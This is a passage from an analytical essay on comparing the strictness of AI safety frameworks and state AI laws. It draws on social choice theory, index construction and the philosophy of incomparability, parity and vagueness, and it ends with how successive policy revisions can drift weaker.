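Giving one dimension priority violates the fifth premise. Suppose risk treatment always comes first and the other dimensions only break ties, because safeguards prevent harm directly. Microsoft then ranks above Google DeepMind by 28% to 27%, although Google DeepMind leads by 15 points on risk identification and eight on risk analysis. Hedden and Nebel find such priority implausible for many concepts, because the smallest lead on one dimension outweighs any lead on the rest.

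The last premise requires a ranking to be both transitive and complete. Majority voting becomes possible if we give up transitivity, but it can produce cycles. If we give up completeness instead, we can use dominance, which leaves half of the pairs in SaferAI's table unranked. Calling every unranked pair a tie would complete the ranking, but the ties would be inconsistent. Anthropic would tie with Meta, and Meta with G42, yet Anthropic would rank above G42. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that any method that allows such ties but keeps Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some group a veto. In a ranking of frameworks, the members would be dimensions, and a framework that led on any of them could not rank below its rival.

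A user who needs only the strictest framework could choose a winner instead of ranking every framework, but Hedden and Nebel note that similar impossibility results apply to methods for choosing winners. Choosing a winner also doesn't explain what makes one losing framework stricter than another.

### What units allow

Arrow limited his methods to ordinal information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Amartya Sen concluded instead that good social decisions need richer information, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Some dimensions of AI laws provide it, since deadlines are measured in hours and fines in dollars. But people can choose different units, which creates another difficulty.

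Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which indices give the same ranking whatever the units. Welsch illustrates how a ranking can depend on units with Dutch data on sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and phosphorus, which over-fertilises soil and water. A tonne of phosphorus does about as much damage as ten tonnes of nitrogen, so one can also state the phosphorus figure as an equivalent amount of nitrogen.

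| | 1980 | 1985 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide (kg per hectare) | 210 | 200 | Better |
| Phosphorus (thousand tonnes) | 306 | 310 | Worse |
| Arithmetic mean | 258 | 255 | Better |
| Arithmetic mean, using nitrogen | 1,635 | 1,650 | Worse |
| Geometric mean | 253.5 | 249.0 | Better |
| Geometric mean, using nitrogen | 801.6 | 787.4 | Better |

The geometric mean keeps the same order, as it did with the rescaled SaferAI scores. In the arithmetic mean, switching to nitrogen makes phosphorus count ten times as much as before.

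The right formula depends on the type of scale. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a natural zero, so only its unit is arbitrary. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the zero is arbitrary too. For an index that must respond to every variable and never jump, Ebert and Welsch's results are roughly as follows.

| Variables | Example | Meaningful index |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio scales with separate units | Amounts of different pollutants | Geometric mean |
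| Ratio scales with a shared unit | Several sums of money | Several, including both means |
| Interval scales with a shared unit | Temperatures in two cities | Arithmetic mean |
| Interval scales with separate units | Temperatures in different units | None |
| One interval scale and one ratio scale | Water temperature and pollution | None |

In the last two cases, the only unambiguous index uses a single variable. In an earlier article for general readers, *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, Ebert and Welsch (2003) point out that temperatures and weights need opposite treatment. Averaging temperatures is safe if they all use the same unit, but multiplying them can give different answers in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

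Fines and deadlines are measured on ratio scales with separate units, so the geometric mean is the formula for combining them. Suppose law J has a maximum fine of $2 million and a reporting deadline of 120 hours, and law K has $1 million and 48 hours. A shorter deadline is stricter, so the fine is divided by the deadline. J scores about 16,700 and K about 20,800. With deadlines in days, the scores are 400,000 and 500,000, so K still ranks higher.

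With equal weights, the formula treats halving the deadline as exactly as important as doubling the fine, which may not match anyone's view. A zero on any one measure also makes the whole score zero, so an index that included the number of audits per year would give both California and New York zero, despite New York's shorter deadline.

An index of AI laws would also have to combine hours and dollars with ordinal judgments, such as how well a law protects whistleblowers. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya about combining different types of scale. It assumes that dimensions with different types of scale are not comparable, that small changes in scores never cause sudden jumps in the ranking, and that the ranking stays the same under every permissible change of scale. Given these assumptions and premises like Arrow's, the ranking can depend on only one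 group of dimensions. Having units for some dimensions is therefore not enough to allow a ranking that reflects all the dimensions.

Hedden and Nebel themselves reject the assumption about changes of scale, which they think confuses a change of units with a change in what is measured. Suppose the number recorded for New York's deadline changes from 72 to 3. Somebody may have converted hours into days, in which case the law is the same and its rank should not change. Or the legislature may have cut the deadline to three hours, which could reasonably change the law's rank. The theorems use only the recorded numbers, which are the same in both cases, so a ranking that has to ignore the conversion must also ignore the shorter deadline.

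If a ranking only has to stay the same when units are converted, many more methods work. Even the arithmetic mean works in the Dutch example, if whoever switches from phosphorus to nitrogen also divides the weight by ten. The mean then falls from 258 to 255 in either unit. An index of AI laws could likewise add fines to deadlines if its designers decided how many dollars of fine are worth one hour of delay, and converted that rate whenever they changed units. Ebert and Welsch's results are most useful to someone who has no such rate and doesn't want the ranking to depend on one.

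The same reasoning applies to ordinal marks. A scorer can assign a value to what each level describes instead of to its label, so renumbering the levels changes nothing. Hedden and Nebel don't say how to find such values, and they acknowledge that there may be no fact about which way of combining the dimensions is correct. With SaferAI's marks, P ranks above Q only if covering one topic in substantial detail is worth more than covering two with limited information and barely mentioning a third. Stelling and colleagues could defend that view, but they would need reasons based on how safety frameworks work, because they chose the percentages themselves.

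## When neither is stricter and they are not equal

Suppose nobody can find a good reason to rank the invented framework P above Q, or Q above P. When no agreed method ranks a pair of policies, at least five explanations are possible:

- One is stricter, but nobody knows which.
- They are equally strict.
- "Stricter" is vague and the pair is a borderline case, as a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of "bald".
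- They are on a par, meaning that they are comparable although neither is stricter and they are not equally strict.
- They are incomparable, meaning that neither is stricter, they are not equally strict, and no other comparison holds.

More research into which policy is stricter is worth paying for if one of them really is, but it would be wasted if the two are incomparable.

### Why an unranked pair is rarely a tie

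Two laws can be unranked without being equally strict. New York's law has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, 72 hours against 15 days, but California's law protects whistleblowers better. If the two laws were equally strict, cutting New York's deadline to 71 hours would make New York's law stricter overall. But California's law would still protect whistleblowers better, so neither would be stricter overall.

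1. Neither of the actual laws is stricter than the other.
2. New York's law with a 71-hour deadline is stricter than its actual law.
3. New York's law with a 71-hour deadline is still not stricter than California's.
4. Therefore the two actual laws are not equally strict.

The conclusion follows because anything stricter than one of two equally strict laws must also be stricter than the other. New York and Illinois, for example, set equal deadlines of 72 hours. If New York cut its deadline to 71 hours, it would be stricter than Illinois on that provision. The argument also applies to company policies. Suppose Anthropic changed version 3.0 of its policy to require keeping audit records for an extra month. Few people who had thought version 3.0 neither stricter nor weaker than version 2.2 would now call it stricter.

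Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they usually apply it to "better". Joseph Raz gave a well-known version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* summarises. A person can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. A slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the original two were not equally good. *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) quotes the test Raz drew from this, which says that two options are incommensurable if neither is better and a third option could be better than one of them but not the other. Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, so he thought that options which met the test could not be compared.

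Anyone who has read the two state laws can confirm all three premises if "stricter" is meant in the permission sense. The premises are harder to defend if it means stricter overall. The first may be false because one law is slightly stricter and we can't tell. Or the laws may be exactly equal and the extra hour makes one stricter without anyone noticing, which would make the third premise false.

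Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies that people are not always just unsure which of two things is better. Someone who tastes a coffee and a tea can know that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. Chang also imagines a committee deciding which of two philosophers has shown more talent in her writings. The members study all the work, consult experts and conclude that neither has. They have positive evidence for this conclusion, so anyone who calls it a mistake should explain why careful people keep making it.

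This reply is good when the question is about the text of a law, which a committee of lawyers could study just as thoroughly. It is much weaker when the question is how well a law protects people, because nobody knows how many catastrophes either state's law will prevent. An analyst who concluded that neither law protects people better would mostly be reporting a lack of data.

Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on judging a particular pair. It can be applied to the state laws by varying New York's maximum fine. With a fine of $1, New York's law would presumably be less strict overall than California's, and with a fine of $10 billion it would be stricter. Chang assumes that a single dollar can't reverse the comparison when the two things compared are so different, so for some fine in between, New York's law is neither stricter nor less strict. The two laws can't be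 equally strict at that fine either, because adding 50 cents would then make New York's stricter and subtracting 50 cents would make it less strict, and a single dollar would have reversed the comparison.

Anyone who takes a weighted index literally has to reject Chang's assumption, because an index can produce an exact tie that a one-dollar difference would break. But few people would defend a ranking that depended on one dollar. An index is probably more precise than the idea of strictness it measures.

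### An objection from grammar

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) hold that the small-improvement argument must contain a mistake. In their view, the logic of words like "taller" and "better" guarantees that, of any two things the word applies to, one is at least as tall, or as good, as the other. If "stricter" is such a word, no two policies are incomparable or on a par.

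One set of their arguments starts from the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the good one is better. For strictness, the principle would be that a strict law is stricter than any law that is not strict. Suppose the 71-hour version of New York's law counts as strict but the actual law does not. If California's law is strict, it must be stricter than New York's actual law. If it is not strict, the 71-hour version must be stricter than California's law. Either result contradicts a premise of the small-improvement argument.

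*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) defends the possibility of incomparability against these arguments. One possible reply is to deny the principle. A law might count as strict because of its audits without being stricter than every law that, for some other reason, falls just short of counting as strict.

The objection may not apply to the permission sense of "stricter", which has the same structure as "stronger" in logic. Dorr and colleagues regard the logical term "stronger" as a technical term, not a genuine comparative. They could treat "stricter" in the permission sense the same way and accept that it leaves some pairs unranked.

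### When a weak policy leads on a trifle

Suppose one company's policy promises only to publish the number of its safety staff every year. Another company has early thresholds, outside audits, good security and a pause commitment, but doesn't publish that number. Each policy is stricter than the other in some respect, so dominance does not rank them, but nearly everyone would still call the second stricter.

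Chang calls this a nominal-notable comparison, between a very poor example of one kind of thing and an excellent example of another. Her example is Mozart and Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. People disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, but not about whether he was more creative than Talentlessi, even though music is just as hard to compare with sculpture in both cases. Cohere's and Anthropic's frameworks are a similar pair. Cohere's scores higher on three minor criteria out of SaferAI's 65, which is a poor reason to call the two incomparable.

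A mixed result, where each of a pair is stricter on some points, shows only that neither dominates the other. To show that the pair is incomparable, one also has to rule out every reasonable way of weighing those points against each other, including the possibility that one side's points hardly matter.

### Parity

Chang uses this kind of comparison to argue for parity. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi. Chang thinks that one small change in a single respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart must therefore also be comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, and so on up the series to Michelangelo. If neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they are not equally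 creative, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls being on a par.

The same argument could start from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. That version could be weakened in small steps until only a page of vague promises remained, which would plainly be less strict than version 3.0. If undoing one small step can never make a comparable policy incomparable with version 3.0, then version 2.2 is comparable with version 3.0 too.

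This resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable" just as the puzzle relies on the vagueness of "heap". Chang anticipated an objection of this kind, but Elson thinks her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

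Chang herself accepts an exception for comparisons that follow a rule against trading one respect off against another. One such rule ranks one state of society above another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Under a rule like this, a small change can make an incomparable pair comparable. Dominance and the permission sense are rules of this type. If version 2.2 permits just one thing that version 3.0 forbids, removing that permission could be enough to make version 2.2 the stricter policy. So even on Chang's view, pairs that are unranked in the permission sense are incomparable rather than on a par.

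Parity is also unlikely to apply when stringency means burden. Chang argues for parity only in comparisons that involve norms or values, and thinks that quantities such as length, which would include a compliance cost in dollars, allow only more, less and equal. Parity is more plausible when people must judge what matters, for example when they weigh a pause commitment against public reports. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's definition of parity, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suits such cases. Under this definition, two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other.

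### Vagueness

Broome argued in "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997) that incomparability and parity don't exist, and that vagueness explains all the supposed cases. His argument depended on his "collapsing principle". Applied to strictness, the principle is that if A is definitely not stricter than B, but it is not definite that B isn't stricter than A, then B is definitely stricter than A.

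We can see how this removes incomparability by comparing California's law with many imagined versions of New York's, from feeble to extremely demanding. If a group of versions in the middle were incomparable with California's law, the top edge of the group should be blurred, because "stricter" is vague. For some version just above the group, California's law would definitely not be stricter, but it would be unclear whether that version was stricter than California's. The collapsing principle implies that the version would definitely be stricter, so the edge can't be blurred. Broome concluded that since "stricter" and similar words plainly are vague, there is no such group.

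Other philosophers soon attacked the principle, and Erik Carlson called it dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). The most damaging counterexample is in Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*. Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large as a holiday destination, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

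Broome now accepts that the collapsing principle is not always true, though he thinks it may hold in ordinary cases. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, also shows how a model of value can contain both vagueness and incommensurability. Vagueness could still explain most of the hard cases. Elson defends that view in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* without using the principle.

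If New York cut its deadline from 72 hours to ten hours, its law would seem closer to being stricter than California's. Vagueness also explains that impression, because more of the acceptable ways of making "stricter" precise would then rank New York's law first. The impression is harder to explain if the laws are simply incomparable both before and after the cut.

Chang objects that people can settle borderline cases by stipulation, but can't settle whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo that way. If someone has to sort a borderline bald man as "bald" or "not bald", they can toss a coin, and two people who sort him differently don't really disagree. People who gave different answers about Mozart and Michelangelo would still have something to argue about.

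"Stricter" seems to lie between these examples. If a legislature defined a "stricter" reporting rule as one with a shorter deadline, officials could apply the definition without getting any fact about strictness wrong. But if Anthropic gave public reports 95% of the weight, critics would say it had misjudged what matters, and they would be right that the dispute was about more than a word. Vagueness explains well why people can't agree on which sense of "stricter" to use, but parity is a more plausible explanation for some disputes about weights.

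### What each diagnosis implies

| Diagnosis | Would more evidence help? | May a regulator choose either? | Is "not less strict than before" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is stricter | Yes | Not if it must choose the stricter one | Nobody knows |
| Equally strict | Only to confirm the tie | Yes | Yes |
| Vague | No, but a definition would | Yes, if it states a definition | Not clearly true or false |
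| On a par | No | Yes, ideally with reasons | Yes |
| Incomparable | No | Yes, since strictness favours neither | Yes |

Versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy are incomparable in the permission sense, and more evidence would not change that because both texts are public. In the protection sense, most likely one is stricter and nobody knows which. The answer depends on whether Anthropic would really have paused and on how much its Risk Reports change its behaviour, so evidence about either would help. The question of which version is stricter overall is probably vague unless it specifies a sense.

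New York's and California's laws are also incomparable in the permission sense once both are in force. Evidence about how much protection each law gives should be easier to get than for Anthropic's policy, since officials can study whether dangers come to light through fast incident reports or through whistleblowers. But officials will need several years of records, and the two laws' effects will be hard to separate because they cover many of the same companies.

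Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, give a further reason to think that questions about protection have answers. They show that two principles about risky choices, together with modest assumptions, rule out many kinds of incompleteness in moral value. The first principle is that one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a gamble is better if it clearly improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's equally good. If they are right, and protection is a matter of how well people's lives go, then of any two laws, one protects people at least as well as the other, though it could be impossible to find out which.

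A regulator's freedom to choose also depends on the wording of its instructions. A rule that is incomparable with another is "not less strict", but it is not "at least as strict" either. The US hazardous-waste statute forbids states from imposing "less stringent" requirements, so, read literally, it allows a state rule that is incomparable with the federal one. California's incident-reporting clause requires a federal rule to be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and an incomparable federal rule would probably fail that test.

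An official who has to choose "the strictest" policy may find that no policy qualifies, because none is at least as strict as all the others. Andersson and Herlitz describe Amartya Sen's solution, which is to allow any option as long as no alternative is better. This works for a single choice but can lead to very bad results over a series of choices.

### How revisions can drift

Suppose a company revises its policy twice.

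| | Outside audit | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Every 12 months | Every 6 months |
| Version 2 | Every 24 months | Every 3 months |
| Version 3 | Every 18 months | Every 9 months |

Version 2 has fewer audits than version 1 but more reports, and version 3 has more audits than version 2 but fewer reports. The company could plausibly call each revision "not less strict" than the one before. But version 3 has fewer audits and fewer reports than version 1, so it is less strict however audits and reports are weighted.

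This could easily happen without anyone planning it. If a company always moves to a cheaper policy when the change is not clearly a weakening, cost determines the direction of every unclear change. Anthropic's revisions have not ended this way so far, since version 3.4 still requires public reports that version 2.2 did not.

Broome discusses the same pattern in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, using an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student in occupied France can stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French forces in Britain. In Broome's version, he stays rather than take a fairly safe journey, then accepts a more dangerous one the next day. Neither choice was clearly worse than its alternative, yet he ends up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one.

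Broome argues that if the comparisons are vague, the student definitely made a mistake, because every precise way of ranking the options makes one of his two choices wrong. There may be no answer to which one. Likewise, at least one of the company's revisions was definitely a weakening, even if nobody can say which. If the versions are instead incomparable or on a par, neither revision alone was a weakening, although the two together were.

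Chang accepts such losses as part of life. In her example, a person chooses interior design over banking and later switches to a banking job without a bonus, which is worse than the one she turned down. Chang thinks people should be free to change direction like this. That is reasonable when the person who changes her mind bears the loss, but much of the harm from a weaker safety policy may fall on the public.

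The problem can also arise within a single comparison if "not less strict" replaces "at least as strict" in the definition of dominance. Hedden shows that replacing "at least as good" with "not worse" in ethics similarly leads to cycles. Suppose policy X is stricter than Y on audits, Y is stricter than Z on thresholds, Z is stricter than X on security, and all other comparisons on those dimensions are unranked. Under the looser definition, X dominates Y, Y dominates Z, and Z dominates X.

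A simple way to guard against drift is to compare each new version with every earlier one. If no version were allowed to be less strict than any earlier version, the company could have adopted version 2 but not version 3. Requiring every version to match the original on each dimension would be more rigid, since it would have ruled out version 2 as well.

Dominance alone is too weak a test. The company could add a trivial duty to version 3, such as publishing the names of its auditors, and version 1 would no longer dominate it. Whoever checks the revisions also needs an agreed range of reasonable weights for the duties, under which publishing names doesn't make up for fewer audits and reports.
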